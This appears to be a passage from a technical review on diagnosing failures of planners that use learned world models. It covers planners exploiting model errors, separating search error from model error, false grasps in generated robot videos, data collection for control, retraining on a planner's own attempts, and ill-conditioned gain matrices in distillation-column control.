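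With a 30-step horizon, the gap for the planner that combined gradients with sampling was within 0.05 of the gaps for pure sampling. This is fair evidence that its gradients did not make exploitation worse, but weaker evidence that no exploitation occurred, since all the planners could have exploited the same errors equally. A baseline of unselected plans could have shown how much of the shared gap came from the learned value V̂ and how much from the search.

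The same study also sorts failures by whether the model predicted the danger. Its model predicts the distance to the nearest hazard as well, so each plan can be checked for safety inside the model. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's collisions came shortly after a plan that had failed this check. The combined planner had only 12 collisions without a recent failed check in 720 episodes. In most cases, then, the model predicted the danger but the planner found no safe plan. An overrated plan may still have led the robot into that position earlier.

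*Dream-MPC* found the small gap on its pendulum task using a version of its planner that searches very little. This version takes five action sequences from a trained policy and improves each with a single gradient step, using 75 model evaluations per decision, while the CEM planner in the same comparison uses 120,000. A planner that considers so few alternatives has little opportunity to find an overrated one. The agent also earned an average of only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, and a small absolute gap is easier to achieve when there is little reward to predict. In other experiments in the paper, longer horizons or more gradient steps sometimes lowered real performance, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

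### Running another planner on the same model

If one planner fails and another succeeds with the same model, the model did not make the failure inevitable. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to divide a planner's failure rate into model error and search error. Let F(M, P) be the failure rate when planner P uses model M. Model error is the lowest F(M, P) that any planner could achieve using only the model's scores and a fixed budget of rollouts and replanning rounds. Search error is F(M, P₀) minus model error, where P₀ is the planner in use.

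Nobody can try every planner, but a single alternative P₁ is enough for a bound on each:

model error ≤ F(M, P₁) and search error ≥ F(M, P₀) − F(M, P₁).

Their alternative came from a mismatch between the actions the models were trained on and those the standard planner tried. The models take actions as input in blocks of five. In the training data for one task, neighboring actions were similar, so most of the variation was between blocks. The standard CEM planner draws all five actions independently, so their random differences largely cancel. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data. The planner therefore rarely tries the sustained pushes found in the data. Yin and colleagues changed CEM to draw one action per block and repeat it five times, without changing the model, the cost function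 or the number of rollouts.

The new planner did better in all nine combinations of three published latent world models (DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WMs) and three simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Wall and PointMaze are navigation tasks.

| Tasks | Episodes | Failures, standard CEM | Failures, changed CEM | Search error, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
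| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, with a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of 38%. On Wall, replacing DINO-WM's predictor with DDP-WM's removed 2 of 13 failures, while replacing the planner removed 11. Ranking world models by planning success may thus partly measure how well each model suits the planner. These tasks were easy, and two of the three models already succeeded about nine times out of ten, so the 55% may not apply to harder tasks.

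Search error in this sense can include exploitation. Yin and colleagues count a failure as search error if a different planner could avoid it, whether the planner overlooked a good plan or found a bad one that the model overrates. To tell the two apart, the engineer has to look again at the gap between the predicted and actual outcomes.

Yin and colleagues ran this check on 24 Push-T episodes with JEPA-WMs. They compared CEM, which carries out the average of its elites, with NG, which carries out the single best-scoring candidate. They ran each planner with independent actions and with actions repeated in blocks. Lower costs are better.

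| Planner | Actions | Moves outside the training range | Median predicted cost | Median cost reached | Successes out of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM | independent | 0% | 0.089 | 0.147 | 17 |
| CEM | repeated | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 | 21 |
| NG | independent | 5.6% | 0.123 | 0.278 | 11 |
| NG | repeated | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 | 6 |

The last row is a clear case of exploitation. The plans' actual cost was four times the predicted cost, more than a third of their moves were larger than any in the training data, and another planner using the same model succeeded in 21 of the 24 episodes. Repeating an action five times carries the agent a long way in one direction, and NG executes the best-scoring candidate even when it is extreme. Averaging the elites kept CEM's moves within the range of the data. The standard CEM planner, in the first row, also stayed within that range, so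 it failed mostly because it didn't find good plans.

A related check is to vary the amount of search. If more candidates improve the predicted return but worsen the real one, the extra search is probably finding errors in the model. In the successive convexification study, giving CEM 128 times as many candidates on the easier task left its return about the same (0.98 to 0.94), but its collision rate rose from 18% to 26%. Each figure comes from about 120 episodes, so the rise could be due to chance.

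### Scoring the plan at the wrong time

Before attributing a failure to model exploitation, the engineer should also check which time step the planner scores. Many planners compare the goal with the predicted state at the end of the horizon, H steps ahead, but carry out only the first K steps before planning again. The score may therefore depend on a state that the system never reaches.

Suppose the goal is two steps away and H is 5. A plan that waits three steps and then goes to the goal ends in the same state as one that goes straight there and stays. If the planner chooses the waiting plan and K is 1, the robot waits one step and plans again. It can then choose to wait again, and so on indefinitely, even though every prediction is correct.

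*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang) shows that the way a planner scores predictions can make a usable model look bad. Scoring the predicted state at step K fixed planning on the block-pushing task and in a two-room environment. On a wider set of standard tasks, summing costs along the predicted trajectory fixed much of the problem.

Timing did not explain all the failures. In a harder version of the two-room task, where the agent must first move away from the goal, the planner succeeded only 26.5% of the time with the best single-number score. Giving it intermediate waypoints and a separate controller to reach them raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Straight-line distance to the goal is a poor guide on such a route, and a better world model would not change that.

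### Replaying the plan in a trusted simulator

Unlike a real robot, a simulator can return to exactly the same state, so the engineer can reset it to the moment of the decision and run the chosen actions without replanning. If the plan fails again, bad luck or a hardware fault is a less likely explanation. The engineer can then run the rejected candidates. If one works and the model scored it below the chosen plan, the model ranked the two plans in the wrong order. If the model scored the working plan higher, the planner is at fault for not choosing it. If none of the candidates works, the search never produced a good plan, though one may still exist.

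To check that the changed planner was not ruling out good plans, Yin and colleagues took 21 recorded Push-T trajectories, replaced each block of five actions with its average and replayed them. All 21 still reached the recorded state 25 steps later. The world model also gave the averaged plans the same median cost as the originals, so its costs could identify good plans of this kind once the planner proposed them.

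The simulator also has errors, and they may match the world model's, especially for contact and friction. *RoboWM Bench*, a benchmark that runs robot actions in simulated copies of real scenes, addresses this by comparing real failures with their simulated reconstructions. An engineer can do the same with a few logged failures before relying on a replay. If the simulator shows a secure grasp where the real robot dropped the cup, its results for other grasps are weak evidence.

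### Inspecting the point of failure

The last step is to find where the prediction and the recording first disagree in a way that affects the outcome. If the model produces video, the engineer can watch the two side by side. For a latent model, the engineer can measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real frame at the same moment. For NG with repeated actions, Yin and colleagues found a median distance of 0.545 in failed episodes and 0.101 in successful ones.

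Checking final positions can also rule out exploitation. JEPA-WMs failed 34 of 96 Push-T episodes with standard CEM. In 18 of them, the block was close to its target, but the pusher, which must also finish in a set place, was not. The changed planner reduced failures of this kind to 5 and left the number of other failures at 16, so its whole advantage on this task came from finishing the last movement.

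*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and real outcomes across 335 recorded episodes of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each episode contains several attempts, and in most of the collection about 40% of the attempts fail. A world model receives the first frame and the recorded actions, then generates the rest of the video. In one example, the real gripper closes beside the fruit and lifts nothing, while the generated video shows it lifting the fruit.

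For each attempt, a vision-language model checks whether the generated final frame meets criteria taken from the real one, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. Another score measures how closely the arms and objects follow their real paths. The results below are for human-operated runs on one robot, the AgiBot G2, scored from 0 to 100.

| World model | Correct outcome, first 30 seconds | Correct outcome, whole episode | Correct position, whole episode |
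| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 25 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 73 |

About 60% of the attempts succeeded, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right that often. Even the best whole-episode result is therefore not impressive. The outcome score does not distinguish false successes from other mistakes, such as a towel in the wrong place, and the generated scene may become incoherent over two minutes.

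The models were generally better at showing the robot than its effect on objects. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 for the position of the robot's arms across three camera views, but 60 for outcomes. O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, cites a similar gap for Cosmos 3, which scored 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. O'Shei attributes the false grasps to training on demonstrations that mostly succeed, in which an object near a closing gripper nearly always moves with it. Duan and colleagues had adapted the models for the AgiBot G2 on data in which about a fifth of the attempts failed or went poorly, but the problem evidently remained.

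No planner chose the actions in these tests, so the errors are ordinary prediction errors, not exploitation. They still show what a planner could exploit. If the model shows near misses as successful grasps, a planner's scores won't favor an accurate grasp over a near miss. An engineer who finds a false grasp in a failed plan should therefore check whether the plan's high score depended on it, by replacing the false frame with the real one and scoring the plan again.

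This comparison is needed even when a generated video looks convincing. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) extracted robot actions from generated videos and executed them in the real world. For most models, success fell to about zero. The extraction step may account for some of that drop, but the videos alone did not reveal the drop.

### Why a good score inside a world model is weak evidence about a policy

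Engineers also use world models to test policies before risking them on hardware. The policy sees a generated frame and chooses an action, the model generates the next frame, and the engineer counts how often the task succeeds. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, states that this method assumes the same actions produce the same distribution of trajectories in the model as in the real environment.

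A policy's score in a world model is least reliable as a guide to its real performance when the policy was trained in that model, or when an engineer picked it from many because it scored best there. In an extreme case, the Doom controller scored almost perfectly in its world model but no better than random play in the real game. A policy trained elsewhere has had no chance to adapt to the model's errors, and several research groups have reported that success rates in world models agree with those on real robots.

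Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, found that success rates in a world model and in a reference environment can match even when the policy fails in different ways. They ran the same policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, which was either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. In one example, the robot in the reference run picks up a cloth and drops it, while the robot in the generated run reaches for the basket. Both runs count as failures, so the success rates match, but an engineer who saw only the generated run would try to correct the policy's choice of target instead of its grip.

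The models' estimates of how often policies fail through bad planning or poor execution were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at showing which policies fail at which stage of a task.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success in the reference simulator. In 95.2% of the tests on RoboTwin, the world model understated the drop. They selected these scenes because success fell in the simulator, so the figure doesn't show how often a model predicts a drop that never happens. For deciding whether to deploy a policy, though, understating a real drop is more dangerous than predicting a false one.

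False successes could explain why a world model ranks policies correctly but understates the differences between them. Suppose the model shows half of all missed grasps as successes. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in reality then scores 95%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 75%. The ranking is still correct, but the difference shrinks from 40 points to 20.

The model's ranking of policies can fail when its error depends on how a policy misses. Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time and misses by a wide margin, so the model wrongly predicts success for only a tenth of its misses and scores it at 73%. Another policy succeeds 60% of the time but misses narrowly, so the model predicts success for four-fifths of its misses and scores it at 92%. An engineer relying on the model would deploy the second policy, which is worse. Thirty trials of that policy on the real robot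 would probably reveal the mistake, with about 18 successes where the model predicts 28.

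## Collecting data and fitting the model for control

If a failure comes from the world model, the obvious fix is to collect more data and refit it. The kind of data matters as well as the amount, because a model can closely match recorded data and still be a poor basis for choosing actions. Control engineers teach this with an example that can be worked by hand.

### Why a close fit can produce an unstable controller

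Åström and Murray's 2008 textbook on feedback gives two pairs of systems, which *Control Theory Tutorial* plots with and without feedback. In one pair, the expression 100/(s + 1) describes a system whose output y obeys dy/dt = −y + 100u, where u is the input. If u jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, y rises smoothly towards 100. In the other system, 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), the input first passes through two short lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as a motor or valve adds. The output still rises towards 100, and the two curves never differ by more than about 4.5. An engineer who recorded the lagged system's response to this jump and fitted the simpler formula to it would therefore see a close fit.

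The formula without lags fails when the engineer closes the loop. Under unit feedback, the input is the gap between the target r and the output y, u = r − y. The formula becomes dy/dt = −101y + 100r, so the output should settle at 0.990r within about 0.05 seconds. On the lagged system, the same controller makes the output oscillate about seven times a second, with the swings growing by about 23% each cycle.

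The lags cause problems when the input changes quickly. Suppose it oscillates at 41 radians per second, or 6.5 cycles per second. The lagged system responds half a cycle late, so subtracting its output in the feedback loop reinforces the oscillation. Since the output is also 1.19 times as large as the input, the oscillation grows with every trip around the loop. The formula without lags predicts a delay of a quarter of a cycle and an output 2.4 times the input. Both factors are small compared with the gain of 100, so this kind of error hardly affects the average error on a recording of slow movements. The lagged system would have been stable with any gain below 84.

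A poor fit can also be harmless. The system 100/(s − 1) obeys dy/dt = y + 100u, and without feedback its output grows without limit when the input jumps from 0 to 1. Five seconds after the jump, it has passed 14,000, while the output of 100/(s + 1) has reached 99. Unit feedback sets u = r − y, which changes the two equations to dy/dt = −99y + 100r and dy/dt = −101y + 100r. The outputs then settle at 1.010r and 0.990r in almost the same time, so an engineer could use either formula to design this controller.

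The tutorial also describes a measure of how differently two systems behave in a feedback loop, known as the ν-gap. Let P₁ and P₂ be the systems' responses at some frequency, written as complex numbers that record both amplitude and delay. The ν-gap is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²)),

provided that the two systems pass a further stability test. If they fail it, the gap is 1, the maximum. Where both systems respond strongly, the divisor is large and a difference counts for little, because feedback can absorb it. The gap between 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1) is 0.02, and the gap between 100/(s + 1) and the lagged system is 0.89.

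A latent world model can predict perfectly and still be poor for planning, because many planners score plans by latent distance to the goal. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that perfect prediction does not determine these distances. Suppose the current state has latent coordinates (0, 0), and two goals lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If an engineer stretches the horizontal axis tenfold and adjusts the predictor to match, the model is as accurate as before, but the goal on that axis is now ten times as far away as the other. Stretching the vertical axis instead would make the other goal the farther one.

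Their experiments suggest this matters in practice. In a two-room task with goals 100 steps away, CEM succeeded 13.3% of the time when it scored plans by latent distance, and 73.0% of the time when it used the same world model but scored plans by a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. But on a two-link arm, the learned estimate lowered CEM's success from 98.7% to 88.0%.

### Designing experiments around the controller

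From about 1990, Michel Gevers, Håkan Hjalmarsson and other control theorists developed identification for control, in which engineers choose the experiment and the fitting criterion to suit the controller. For the lagged system, they would use an input that varies strongly at frequencies around 41 radians per second, where the delay determines whether the loop is stable. They can accept a sizable error in the model's slow response, since feedback corrects it.

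The data also have to determine the model. An input that varies enough for this is called persistently exciting. A constant input determines only one number, the steady output per unit of input, while a sine wave determines two, the amplitude and delay of the output at its frequency. Random noise contains all frequencies and can in principle determine a linear model of any size. Formally, an input is persistently exciting of order n if a weighted sum of n successive values is always zero only when all the weights are zero. Neural networks have no comparably simple test, and their developers speak more loosely of coverage.

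Routine operating data tend to be poor because a controller that does its job keeps everything nearly still. It also ties the input to the state. Take a system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), which runs away if left alone, and suppose the existing controller always applies u = −0.7x. The recorded states then follow x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). The model

x(t+1) = 0.64x(t) + 0.2u(t)

fits every transition exactly, because 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5, yet it understates the effect of the input by a factor of five. According to this model, u = −3.2x would bring the state to zero in a single step. On the real system 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, so the state doubles in size at every step and keeps changing sign.

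This is model exploitation with only two parameters, and no amount of data from the old controller would prevent it. With a small random signal added to the input, the state no longer fully determines it. The uncertainty of the estimates is inversely proportional to the size of that signal and to the square root of the length of the recording. Doubling the signal therefore reduces uncertainty as much as recording for four times as long, but it also disturbs normal operation twice as much.

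Qu and colleagues point out that a model fitted to driving logs can learn that braking raises the risk of a collision, because drivers brake hard when a crash is near. A planner using this model would avoid braking even when braking would prevent a crash.

Gevers, Hjalmarsson and others found that, under idealized conditions, the most useful data come from running the system with the controller that the engineer is trying to design. Engineers don't have that controller in advance, so they alternate between fitting a model and designing a controller, running each new controller to collect data for the next fit.

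On the lagged system, a cautious engineer might first try a gain of 50. The output would settle, but only after oscillations that shrink by about half in each cycle. The formula without lags predicts no oscillation, so this test would reveal the lags while the system is still safe. An engineer who started at a gain of 100 would discover them only once the system was unstable.

Alternating between fitting the model and designing the controller is not guaranteed to produce the best controller, even if every fit and every design is optimal by its own criterion. Each new controller also takes the system into conditions that the latest data may not cover, which is a good reason to change the controller in small steps.

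### Retraining on the planner's own attempts

Machine learning researchers alternate in much the same way, using an approach that Richard Sutton introduced as Dyna in 1991. Sommer and Schilling use Dyna with RP1, a planner that is itself a small neural network. RP1 starts from a plan of zeros and revises it eight times. Each time, it receives the current plan, the estimated number of steps from the plan's predicted end state to the goal, and the gradient of this estimate with respect to the actions. It needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. However, RP1 trains entirely inside a frozen world model, so it can learn to exploit the model's errors, as the Doom controller did.

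Sommer and Schilling found such errors on OGBench Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube to a target. In some failed episodes, the gripper had missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would move with the arm anyway. They ran the trained planner for 3,600 episodes in the simulator, mixed the results half and half with the original expert data, fine-tuned the world model on the mixture, and retrained the planner. They did this twice for each of two world models, PLDM and LeWorldModel, and kept whichever round did better on separate validation episodes.

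Doing nothing counts as a success in 56% of the episodes with goals 25 steps away, so the paper also reports an adjusted score. This score is the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner gains.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after | Round kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% | 2 |
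| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% | 1 |

Retraining removed more than half of the failures with PLDM and about a third with LeWorldModel. The imaginary grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel, though the planner could still exploit other errors. It is less clear how much of the gain came from using the planner's own failures, because the experiment did not compare them with an equal number of extra episodes from another source, such as random plans.

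Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, retrain DINO-WM in two ways. One of these, online world modeling, takes the first and last states of a recorded trajectory and uses a gradient planner to find actions that the model predicts will lead from one to the other. It then runs those actions in the simulator and trains the model on the resulting states. On the block-pushing task Push-T, the original model's error was larger on the planner's trajectories than on the recorded ones, and after retraining it was smaller.

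This method depends on having a simulator or a robot to run the plans. In these tasks a simulated run of 25 steps took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds in the world model. Adversarial world modeling, their alternative, uses only the recordings. Given a latent state z, an action a and the next latent state z′, it looks for the small changes δ to the inputs that increase the prediction error most. It then trains the model f to predict z′ from the changed inputs, by minimizing the average of

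max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where the maximum runs over all changes within a set bound. In practice, a single gradient step approximates the worst change.

This set of changes covers only the model's inputs, unlike an uncertainty set in robust control, so the training guarantees nothing about the real system. It does make the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so the gradient planner is less likely to get stuck. However, the training target is slightly wrong, because a different action usually leads to a different next state. If the bound on the changes is too large, the model could learn to ignore small differences between actions.

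The table gives success rates in percent. The gradient planner uses the standard optimizer Adam and replans as it goes, while CEM carries out a single plan without revising it.

| Task | Planner | Original model | After online training | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | Gradient | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | Gradient | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| Wall | Gradient | 80 | 80 | 94 |
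| Push-T | CEM | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| PointMaze | CEM | 90 | 62 | 88 |

Adversarial training did best with the gradient planner on all three tasks, although it needs fewer resources and never trains the model on the real outcomes of bad plans. Part of the original weakness was therefore probably that the planning objective was hard to optimize, not that the model lacked data on the states the plans lead to.

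### When failures are too dangerous to collect

A robot arm that misses a cube while collecting data loses only a few seconds, but a car that makes mistakes on real roads could hit pedestrians. Qu and colleagues therefore stage failures in CARLA, a driving simulator. They use 13 partly trained versions of a driving agent, which brake late, leave their lane and run red lights, along with copies of a fully trained agent, the expert. On some runs, they disturb the expert's actions with random noise or scripted mistakes, such as staying on the throttle when it should brake for a hazard. The script triggers this mistake only while the expert could still stop in time. Whichever agent is driving, the system also records the action the expert would have taken at every step and the expert's estimate of how good the situation is.

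The resulting dataset covers 22 million steps, or about 610 hours of driving, with 30,566 collisions and 10,185 red-light violations. The partly trained drivers caused most of the collisions, but the expert also had 1,669 in its roughly 280 hours of undisturbed driving, so its labels are not always reliable.

Because some drivers fail to brake where others do, the data help separate the effect of braking from the danger that prompts it. When the expert would brake for a hazard, a collision within the next 1.6 seconds is about half as likely if the driver actually brakes. An extra training term penalizes the model for predicting that harder braking raises the risk. This assumption can be false, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. The researchers therefore left the term out of the later training on another benchmark, where the surrounding traffic replays recordings and cannot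 react.

The main experiments compare controllers that use the same collected data, so they don't isolate the value of the staged failures. The best evidence of that value comes from collecting another 6.5 million steps, aimed mainly at encounters with pedestrians, which the original data covered least. After full retraining, collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometers, and those with vehicles fell from 20.6 to 16.0. But the share of episodes in which the car got stuck rose from 6.6% to 11.0%. The overall driving score rose from 0.77 to 0.80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

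The expert's labels may matter less than the failures. DreamerV3, a general-purpose method, scored 0.82 when it learned from the enlarged collection with the expert's encoder but without its labels, about the same as the full system. TD-MPC2 scored only 0.43 with the same data and encoder, so driving performance also depends on the method.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a way to repair the model without running any plans. A person looks at two predicted transitions and picks the more physically plausible one. If the model assigns them log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is 1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)), and training adjusts the model to make the person's actual choices likely. The person must be asked which transition is more realistic, not which is better. Someone asked which of two maze runs is better might choose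 the one that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and this would reinforce the model's error.

Such a choice conveys at most one bit, whereas a recorded transition reveals the whole next state. Starting from scratch, the method needed about a million choices to match what a model learns from 1,000 real transitions. At five seconds per choice, that is about 1,400 hours of work. Repairing an existing model takes far less work. RENEW trains three models and collects choices mainly for situations where their predictions disagree. For 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 choices, or a little over two hours at the same pace, raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Selecting the situations at random raised it to 93.2%.

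These figures come from a program that knew the true next state, whereas people would make mistakes and tire. In the main comparison, on two simple tasks with continuous states, random questions gave lower errors than targeted ones. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement between the models, but not how well a planner does afterwards. The repair looks most promising for errors that anyone can see, such as an arm that lifts a cube it never touched. People would find it much harder to judge whether a car's predicted stopping distance is two meters too short.

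### Forgetting and new errors after retraining

Training on new data can worsen predictions that a model already made well. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on 100,000 choices about randomly selected situations raised the model's error from 0.0377 to 0.0428, while the same number of targeted choices lowered it to 0.0257. Random selection probably raised the error because it often picked transitions that the model already predicted correctly, and training on the model's own inaccurate samples disturbed those predictions.

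Most of the safeguards involve the original data. Sommer and Schilling keep half of each training mixture from the expert recordings and penalize the encoder for moving latent states away from their previous positions. Qu and colleagues also draw half of every batch from the original data when they train their model further on a million steps of its planner's driving. They keep the encoder and the estimate of long-term value fixed because the expert supplies no new labels at this stage. RENEW cannot mix in old data because it assumes that the developer has the model but not the original recordings to train on.

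Protecting too much of the model from updates can waste the new data. When Qu and colleagues updated only the predicted dynamics, the driving score rose by 0.02, which could be chance, and collisions with pedestrians did not fall. When they also updated the predictions of reward and collision risk, the score rose by 0.07. A planner uses these predictions to choose its actions, so they need to be accurate in the situations those actions create.

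Retraining can also introduce errors that a different planner exploits. Online world modeling cut CEM's success on PointMaze from 90% to 62%, possibly because the new data came from the gradient planner and CEM searches elsewhere. When CEM replanned during the task, online world modeling raised its success from 90% to 96%, so new measurements seem to have made up for the errors. Parthasarathy and colleagues report that adversarial training made the gradient planner more accurate but CEM less accurate in a task where a robot arm pushes small particles into a shape.

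More rounds don't always bring further gains. In Sommer and Schilling's validation episodes, the success rate with PLDM rose from 83.25% after the first round to 90.33% after the second, while with LeWorldModel it fell from 93.00% to 92.75%. After each round, the planner searches a changed model and may find errors that it didn't exploit before.

The errors that remain are hard to find in old recordings. When Qu and colleagues replayed crashes from their training data, the model gave at least 95% of them a probability above 50% of happening within its 1.6-second horizon, measured in the last second before impact. In test drives, the final system had 68 collisions while moving, and its model had given only about 5% of them a probability that high beforehand. The planner had already rejected most plans whose danger the model could predict, so the remaining crashes were mainly ones the model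 failed to predict. An engineer therefore has to test each retrained model on fresh runs with the planner that will use it, and keep the older version if it does better.

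## Finding the directions in which small model errors do most harm

Retraining leaves some errors in the model, so an engineer needs to know which ones matter. The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. A 20% error can change one plan's outcome by 20% but make another's fifteen times too large, because the second plan relies on large actions that almost cancel. Process engineers learned this from chemical plants, and their standard example is small enough to work by hand.

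### A distillation column worked by hand

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. The operator can change the reflux, which is condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup, which is vapor produced at the bottom. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, use a simple linear model of a column whose top product should be 99% light component and whose bottom product should be 1%. If the operator changes the reflux by L and the boilup by V, the share of light component in each product eventually changes by

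top = 0.878L − 0.864V and bottom = 1.082L − 1.096V.

Suppose we want to raise the top share by one small unit and leave the bottom share unchanged. Solving the two equations gives L = 39.94 and V = 39.43. Such a small result takes large changes because their effects nearly cancel. The top share changes by 35.07 − 34.07 = 1, and the bottom share by 43.22 − 43.22 = 0.

Valves and flow meters are never exact. If the reflux changes by 20% more than commanded and the boilup by 20% less, the actual changes are 47.93 in reflux and 31.54 in boilup. The top share then rises by 42.08 − 27.25 = 14.83 and the bottom share by 51.86 − 34.57 = 17.29. If both changes were 20% larger than commanded, the top share would rise by 1.2 and the bottom share would stay the same, which is harmless.

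Physically, this happens because the flow of top product equals boilup minus reflux. The plan is meant to lower this flow by only 0.51, but the two errors make it fall by 16.4. Both products are very sensitive to this flow, because the column has to let out about as much at the top as there is light component in the feed.

Engineers call such a system ill-conditioned because its response depends strongly on the direction of the input. For input changes of length 1, where length is √(L² + V²), the largest output change is 1.972, when reflux and boilup move in opposite directions, and the smallest is 0.0139, when they move together. These are the singular values of the gain matrix. Their ratio, 141.7, is the condition number, which measures how strongly the response depends on direction. Both singular values can be checked against the four gains above. The squares of the gains add up to 3.889,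 which matches the sum of the squared singular values, and 0.878 × 1.096 − 0.864 × 1.082 = 0.0274, which matches their product.

Small errors in the gains themselves could be even worse. If the first and last gains were 0.7% smaller and the other two 0.7% larger, the difference of products would be almost zero, and no combination of inputs could move the top alone. With slightly larger errors, the difference would change sign, and the inputs computed from the model would push the column the wrong way. Skogestad and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for a real column because its gains vary together when operating conditions change.

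### What feedback can repair

The figures 14.83 and 17.29 describe the column before any feedback correction. Skogestad and colleagues also simulate it with feedback, using the same input errors and the same target. They rate each controller by its worst response to any input error within a limit of 20% for slow changes and more for fast ones. They compute the rating with a method for uncertainty whose structure is known. A controller rated below 1 meets their specification.

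| Inputs the controller adjusts | Controller | Response with input errors | Worst-case rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflux and boilup | Inverse of the model | Both outputs peak near 6 before settling | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup | Two separate loops | Hardly affected, but slow to settle | 1.70 |
| Reflux and boilup | Optimized for the worst case | Settles much faster than the separate loops | 1.06 |
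| Top product flow and boilup | Inverse of the model | Close to the prediction | 0.97 |

The inverse controller computes the inputs that the model predicts will produce the desired change, as in the calculation by hand. Without errors, it has a time constant of 1.43 minutes in every direction, which looks ideal. With separate loops, one adjusts the reflux based on the top product and the other adjusts the boilup based on the bottom product, without accounting for the coupling between them. Their time constant is 0.21 minutes in the easy direction and 30 minutes in the hard one. The loops eventually reach the same large inputs, but slowly enough for feedback to correct the errors on the way. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) found the same pattern in a more realistic study.

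In the last row, the controller sets the flow of top product directly and lets the reflux follow. To raise only the top share by one unit, it lowers this flow by 0.51 and raises the boilup by 39.43. If the flow changes 20% too much and the boilup 20% too little, the outputs change by 0.98 and 0.22 instead of the intended 1 and 0. The column and the percentage errors are the same as before, but an error in boilup no longer disturbs the sensitive flow.

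The condition number would not have predicted this, since it is still 70.8. A better warning sign for independent errors in the inputs is the relative gain array. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it comes down to the number

λ = ad/(ad − bc).

λ is 35 when the inputs are reflux and boilup, and 0.45 when they are top product flow and boilup. Unlike the condition number, λ doesn't depend on the units. In *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi (2022) lowered the condition number of a refinery column from 11.7 to 2.7 just by rescaling its inputs and outputs. They suggest 12 as a reasonable upper limit for λ in an industrial controller.

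### Controls that exist only in the model

Industrial MPC has the same problem when two inputs have nearly proportional effects. The hard direction in a real column exists, although it is difficult to use, but one that appears in a fitted model may be only noise. Suppose two valves have identical effects, with every true gain equal to 1, but the fitted gains are 1.00 and 0.98 on the first output and 0.99 and 1.00 on the second. The model predicts that opening the first valve by 33.6 and closing the second by 33.2 will raise the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged. In reality, both outputs rise by about 0.3.

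An optimizer can find a degree of freedom in the model that the real system lacks. Harb, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) write in *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control* that MPC may "attempt to exploit these apparent degrees of freedom", which is model exploitation in a purely linear model.

Checking the full model once isn't enough, because controllers drop an output when its sensor fails, which can leave an ill-conditioned problem even if the original was well-conditioned. Harb and colleagues studied a unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products, with 8 inputs and 13 outputs. The full matrix passed their test, but removing a single output caused a problem in 4 of the 13 cases. Without one measurement of the light gas oil, for example, the controls for light and heavy gas oil became almost interchangeable. Qin and Badgwell (2003), who surveyed commercial MPC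 products, therefore recommend examining the condition number every time the controller runs.

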